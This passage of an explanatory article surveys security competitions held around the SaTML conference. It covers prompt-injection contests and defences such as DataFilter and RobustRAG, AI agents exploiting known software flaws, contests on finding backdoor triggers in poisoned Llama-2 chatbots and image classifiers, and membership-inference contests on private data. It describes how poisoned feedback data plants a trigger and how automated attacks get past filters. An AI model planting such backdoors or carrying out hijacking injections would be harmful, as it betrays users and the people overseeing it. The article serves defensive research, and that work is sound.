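This was closer to how a company defends a product, and the second contest also had a more realistic target, since an assistant that can act for its user can do more damage than one that reveals a string. But neither contest measured how often criminals attempt such attacks or how much harm they do, or tested giving the assistant fewer powers. Wang's team included a simple version of this restriction in their comparison. The agent chose its tools before reading any outside material and could not use others afterwards. The strongest standard attack then succeeded 6.4% of the time, but the agent completed only 68.0% of its tasks.

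The models in both contests are now old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. NIST, the US standards agency, helped analyze a later public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

### Agents as the attackers

In the 2026 contest, competitors built AI agents to carry out the attacks. SaTML had announced an Agentic System Capture-the-Flag with one track for attack and another for both attack and defense. Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026) describes a version that covers only attack. Each agent had 15 minutes and $10 of model use per task to exploit known flaws in software such as LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models.

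The AgentCTF x AgentXploit Competition was only partly about prompt injection, since many flaws in AI software are ordinary programming mistakes. Its agentbeats repository includes a judge agent that scores each attempt out of five. Teams had ten public tasks to practice on, and the organizers kept ten others hidden. Entries closed on March 20, three days before the Munich session.

The Berkeley center published each team's average on the public tasks and on all 20. The averages on the hidden tasks follow from these.

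| Team | Public tasks | Hidden tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberForge | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.35 |
| Lyraix AI | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| DeoGaze | 4.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| SafeAI | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.65 |
| Hestia | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

CyberForge won, but Lyraix AI did best on the hidden tasks, which the teams had not seen. DeoGaze came first on the public tasks but fourth on the hidden ones. The most likely reason is that some teams had fitted their agents too closely to the public tasks, although with ten tasks in each set, one or two failures noticeably change a team's score.

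The scores show that agents can exploit many published flaws cheaply and without help. They are weaker evidence that agents can find new ones, because the models' training data may have included descriptions of the published flaws. Teams also chose their own models, so a high rank could reflect a strong model rather than a well-designed agent.

### DataFilter and a stronger attacker

Two defenses in the 2026 program differ in whether their security is measured or guaranteed. DataFilter, the model that deletes injected commands from incoming text, has measured security but no guarantee. Wang and colleagues started with about 19,000 public examples, each pairing an instruction with a text. They inserted a stray instruction into each text and trained a small Llama model to return the text without it. They also included unaltered texts so that the filter would learn to leave harmless material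 alone.

The filter also needs the user's request as input. An early version that didn't have the request stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting anything that looked like an instruction. That would ruin an email containing a to-do list, for example.

DataFilter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% across three benchmarks, while usefulness fell by about one percentage point. The team then wrote attacks aimed at the filter itself, some of which addressed it directly, and at most 1.0% of these succeeded.

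Finally, they used an automated attack in which a strong language model repeatedly rewrites an injection, building on the versions that work best. On AgentDojo, this attack succeeded 83% of the time against the filter, compared with 93% against PromptArmor and 100% with no defense.

The same filter therefore let through about 2%, 1% or 83% of attacks, depending on the attacker. This is the main reason to test defenses against adaptive attackers, but "adaptive" can cover very different amounts of effort, and a few hand-written attempts by a defense's own inventors are a weak test. Wang's team calls the automated attack an unrealistic but useful worst case, because it assumes full knowledge of the system and its defenses. How long it stays unrealistic depends partly on the price of running such a search, just as the case for ignoring gradient attacks depends on the price of tools.

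### What RobustRAG guarantees

RobustRAG is the certified defense against planted passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves RobustRAG's guarantee differently for each method of combining the model's separate answers.

The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, gets an answer from each, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces one passage, the other nine votes are unaffected. If the leading answer is more than one vote ahead among those nine, the planted passage can't change the result.

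For free-text answers, one version of the system counts keywords. When all ten passages produce an answer, it keeps only words that appear in at least two answers, which excludes any word found only in the attacker's answer. The attacker can still get a word kept if it appears in just one other answer. Xiang's team therefore lists every set of words that the system could keep, generates an answer from each set, and uses the worst answer as the guarantee.

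With one bad passage in ten, they could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and to 26–38% of questions with short written answers, over two datasets. Each dataset was a sample of 100 questions.

The guarantee is a minimum, and the system did much better against known attacks. In one setting, it was guaranteed to answer 38% of questions correctly, and it answered 72% correctly under the two attacks the team tried. Accuracy under the best possible attack lies somewhere between those numbers. A test that finds only weak attacks gives too high a figure, as the first DataFilter results did. A proof may give too low a figure because it can't rule out attacks that nobody could carry out.

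Researchers need clean passages and the correct answer to calculate the guarantee. They can therefore report how many questions in a test set are safe, but a user can't check whether the guarantee covers a new answer. The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages, and disappears when the attacker controls half of them. It covers the quality of an answer, so it would not by itself protect an assistant that can send email.

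## What did its contests on backdoors and privacy find?

A company can inspect the inputs to a model for prompt injections, but a backdoor may already be in the model when the company downloads it. SaTML accepted two contests on backdoors for 2024 and three for 2026, counting the two on space operations separately. Defenders received much more help in some of these contests than in others.

### Triggers in five chatbots

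Companies teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests partly through human feedback. People mark the better of two answers, and the model is trained to favor the kinds of answers they prefer. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich showed that a dishonest rater could abuse this process by writing harmful requests that end in a secret string and marking the answers that comply as better. The trained model then tends to comply with harmful requests that end in the string, but still refuses other harmful requests.

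*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the strings that trigger backdoors in language models. The organizers trained five copies of Llama-2 7B, each with its own trigger, and poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although Rando and Tramèr had found that 5% was enough.

To measure harm, the organizers supplied a reward model, trained on the same comparisons without the poison. It reads a question and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for safer answers. Each team proposed one string per chatbot. The organizers added it to 2,300 private test questions, averaged the rewards, and summed the five averages:

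Score = Σⱼ meanᵢ r(qᵢ, Mⱼ(qᵢ + tⱼ)).

Here Mⱼ is a chatbot, tⱼ is the string proposed for it, qᵢ is a question, and r is the reward. The lowest score won. The last column below is calculated from the scores.

| Strings used | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| TML (first place) | −33.4 | 91% |
| Krystof Mitka (second) | −29.7 | 84% |
| Cod (third) | −20.4 | 65% |
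| The planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

There were 12 valid entries. Five of them ended above zero, and the last scored slightly worse than no string at all.

TML's winning 91% is the share of the planted triggers' harm that its strings reproduced, not the share of triggers it found. On the fourth chatbot, its string shared no text with the planted trigger but made the answers more harmful. On the first, its string closed only about two thirds of the gap in harmfulness between answers without a trigger and answers with the planted one. Mitka came second but found one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. Any string that works is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but an investigator searching the logs for earlier attacks needs the real trigger.

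TML and Mitka both compared the chatbots with one another. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of numbers for each that changes during training. The five chatbots started from the same base model and had nearly the same training, so the numbers for most tokens should have changed in similar ways. The tokens of a trigger were the exception, because they were unusually common in one chatbot's training data. TML looked for the tokens whose numbers differed most between models. This cut about 32,000 candidates to between 33 and 62 for four of the chatbots and to 480 for the other, which made trial and error feasible.

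A company that downloads one chatbot rarely has four other versions of it with different backdoors. It might compare the chatbot with its public base model, but ordinary safety training would have shifted many tokens too. Cod's result is a better guide to what such a company could do, because Cod searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, without comparing the models. Cod made little progress on the fifth chatbot. It also had some help, because it took its examples of harmful answers from a model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned earlier. All the teams knew that every model had a backdoor, and a month before the deadline the organizers told them that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

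Running the contest took a lot of work, and Rando and colleagues were unsure whether such contests do much for frontier research. It did help newcomers. Two of the three winning teams could not have taken part without the organizers' computing grants, and all three went to the conference.

### Showing people what triggers a classifier

A contest run from MIT the same year tested whether interpretability tools, which are used to look inside a model, can help a person find a backdoor. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The contest used a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image model, with 12 known backdoors. These had three kinds of trigger: a small patch such as a smiley face, a style such as jellybean texture over the whole picture, or an ordinary object. For example, a fork in the picture could make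 the model answer "cicada".

Entrants used their tools to produce ten images or captions for each trigger. The organizers showed these to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries. Jieun Yun and colleagues at UNIST, a South Korean university, came first and set a new record, ahead of Hayden Moore and colleagues, Angus Nicolson, and the pair of Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow. The test gave people a short list that contained the answer, but someone debugging a real model has no such list.

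A second challenge came closer to that situation. The model had four more backdoors whose triggers the organizers kept secret, and entrants had to name the triggers without a list of options. Yun's team and Nicolson got all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two other entries got three, and a fifth got one. The backdoors were weak, working at most 40% of the time, which makes the result more impressive. But both perfect entries compared the suspect model with a clean one. Nicolson's tool, for instance, ranked concepts by how much more they affected the suspect model than the clean one.

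Style triggers remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues could not tell whether the tools fail to reveal them or people fail to recognize them.

### Anti-BAD: suppressing a backdoor without finding it

A company may not care what a backdoor's trigger is as long as the trigger stops working. In the Anti-BAD Challenge for 2026, teams received backdoored language models and had to get good answers from them on a mix of clean and poisoned inputs. They had no training data, no information about the triggers and no clean version of the model. The challenge had two tasks each in writing English text, classifying English text and classifying text in more than 35 languages. In the final phase, a defense had to run within 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

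These rules are much stricter than those of 2024, with the large exception that defenders again had related models to compare. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit*, teams received three backdoored models with the same architecture for each task, and ACL's *Call for Participation* says that the organizers had poisoned each by a different method. The organizers' baseline simply averaged the three models' weights, which keeps what the models share, mainly their ordinary skills, and dilutes what only one of them has, such as its backdoor.

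The organizers of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) announced the results on February 18. Six of the nine teams in the final ranking beat the baseline, which scored 81.15 out of 100. AIST_ICT won with 90.98, and UNIST came second with 87.07. Models that the organizers had trained on clean data scored 87.45.

The score combines usefulness with suppression of the backdoor, so AIST_ICT's higher score than a clean model does not mean its defense was safer than having no backdoor. A clean model has no backdoor to suppress, so it probably lost points mainly on ordinary accuracy, which combining models can improve. Simple averaging also beat the clean models on both writing tasks, where it scored slightly higher than AIST_ICT. The winner gained its lead in classification, scoring about 20 points more than the baseline on each English task.

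According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, the organizers first planned to subtract the rate of successful attacks from the rate of correct answers. The final scores are instead geometric means of usefulness and suppression, so a defense has to do well on both. The leaderboard does not list the two parts separately, so it doesn't show how often the triggers still worked, which is the number a user would most want.

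### Spacecraft and suspicious summaries

The two contests on space operations grew out of a project that the European Space Agency funded. Both took place on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, in the summer of 2025, months before the Munich conference.

The Trojan Horse Hunt was about models that forecast a spacecraft's telemetry, the measurements it sends to the ground. Controllers retrain such models regularly, so an attacker has repeated chances to poison them. In the worst case, false forecasts could send a spacecraft into its protective safe mode repeatedly. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers made 45 altered versions of one clean model. In 44 of them, a certain pattern in the recent measurements, called the trigger, made the model repeat that pattern in its forecast. The last had no backdoor. Teams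 had to reconstruct the triggers using the clean model, its training data and the trigger length.

The organizers scored the average error as a fraction of each trigger's range, so 0 was perfect. Submitting a flat line for every trigger scored 0.173, and the organizers' own method scored 0.150. Ambros Marzetta, of the Swiss telecom company Swisscom, won with 0.044. Only about half of the 217 teams beat the flat line.

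Marzetta's method used the fact that the backdoor copies its trigger. Let f be the poisoned model, X ordinary data and δ a guess at the trigger. The guess changes the forecast by

G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X).

For the true trigger T, G(T) is approximately T. Marzetta could therefore enter a guess, use the model's response as the next guess, and repeat. This works only from a good starting point, so the program first tried 35 simple shapes and refined the best one. The program took 13 hours for all 45 models, while the runner-up's took one hour and scored 0.051.

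The trick depends on how the organizers designed the backdoor. If a trigger caused an unrelated change in the forecast, the response would not resemble the trigger. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack, with simple shapes and a fixed length. They had expected some teams to compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models, but none of the leading methods they could document did so. The set had only one harmless model, so the contest measured very little about false alarms. The runner-up's program never reached a final answer for that model, and the team entered zero by hand.

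*Fake or Real* (Kaczmarek, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) describes the Impostor Hunt, in which teams received pairs of summaries of articles from a European Southern Observatory journal. A normal language model wrote one summary in each pair and a maliciously altered one wrote the other. Teams had to pick the genuine summary without access to any model. Some fakes were obvious, such as a text about dinosaurs, but others were coherent and harder to spot. Guessing would be right half the time. Kaczmarek and colleagues wrote the paper 20 days after the contest started, when 250 teams had entered, so it has no final ranking.

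The table compares what the defenders had in each contest.

| Contest | Goal | Models to compare with | Known about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chatbots, 2024 | Find the trigger | Four siblings with other triggers | Its effect, and hints about the text |
| Image classifier, 2024 | Help people identify the trigger | A clean model | The kinds of trigger |
| Anti-BAD, 2026 | Stop the backdoor working | Two siblings with other backdoors | Almost nothing |
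| Trojan Horse Hunt, 2026 | Reconstruct the trigger | The clean original | Its length and effect |
| Impostor Hunt, 2026 | Spot the altered model's text | None | One text in each pair is fake |

None of these contests recreated the situation of a company that has downloaded one model, can inspect its weights, and has no related model to compare it with. Teams in the Impostor Hunt also had no related models, but they could not examine the model, and they had a genuine summary alongside each fake one.

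### Who was in the training data?

SaTML's first privacy contest, in 2023, tested membership inference on models for images, shopping records and text. Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition* (2023) reports 509 entries from 58 participants. One anonymous person, tianjian10, won all four tracks. The organizers gave everyone access to the models' weights, but most entries, including all the winners, used only the models' outputs.

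The organizers had trained some models without differential privacy, some with ε = 10 and some with ε = 4. The models with ε = 4 were the hardest to attack, and their protection was stronger than the mathematical guarantee. If an attacker wrongly flags 10% of the people who were not in the data, the basic definition of differential privacy at ε = 4 still allows the attacker to identify up to 1 − 0.9·e⁻⁴, or about 98%, of those who were.

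The MIDST challenge in 2025 tested whether synthetic data protects people's privacy. A bank or hospital can publish artificial records in place of real ones, using a model that has learned the statistics of the originals. In *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026) tested three diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records. Their employer, the Vector Institute, had taught companies to use the same models at a boot camp a few months earlier.

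The organizers trained each model on 20,000 transactions from a public dataset about a Czech bank. They gave the teams real transactions, half of them from the training data, and asked how likely each was to have come from that data. To help teams develop attacks, the organizers also released 30 practice versions of each model along with their training data. The score was the share of training transactions an attack identified while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the others, so random guessing would score 10%.

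| The attacker had | Data | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its synthetic data | One table | 46% | 39% |
| The model and its synthetic data | Several linked tables | 35% | — |
| Only the synthetic data | One table | 25% | 22% |
| Only the synthetic data | Several linked tables | 23% | 20% |

The contest had 71 participants, and a team called Tartan Federer won every track. The lower two rows most closely match a bank that publishes synthetic records but keeps its model private. Attackers did clearly better than chance there, so synthetic data is not automatically anonymous.

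How much a real attacker would learn also depends on how rare members are. Half the records in the contest were members, so about 82% of the records flagged by the 46% attack were members. But the bank's full table has around a million transactions, and each model trained on 2% of them. An attacker who tested the whole table with the same settings would catch 9,200 members and wrongly flag 98,000 other records, so less than 9% of the flagged records would be members. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer records but also catch fewer members.

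The winning team describes its attack in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025). Attacks designed for image models had worked poorly on tables. The team found that success depended heavily on the random noise used to test a record. It therefore measured the model's errors with many kinds and amounts of noise, and trained a second model to interpret those errors.

Some of the low scores may reflect a lack of effort by attackers. Teams attacking the linked tables could have ignored the extra information and used their single-table attack. Yet in the track with access to the model, the winning score fell from 46% on single tables to 35% on linked ones, and no other team did significantly better than guessing. Most teams also attacked only one of the two single-table models, TabDDPM. Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether the other, TabSyn, is safer or just less familiar.

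Another 2025 contest applied membership inference to models that answer questions about documents. An attacker can ask such a model several questions about one document, and the combined answers may reveal more than any single answer. The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, also held for the 2025 meeting, tested whether detectors could still identify malware when apps were disguised and as malware changed over time.

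In PET-ARENA, a 2026 contest that Oblivious and TikTok organized with Tramèr, contestants attacked a database that answers only questions about groups, such as a total or an average. Even these answers can expose a person, because if someone asks for a department's total salary and then for the total without one employee, the difference is that employee's salary. Privacy-preserving databases add noise or restrict queries to prevent this. TikTok announced a deadline of January 16, 2026, while OpenUK's *PET ARENA CTF Competition* lists February 6 and €7,000 in prizes, so the organizers probably extended the contest. They do not appear to have published the results.
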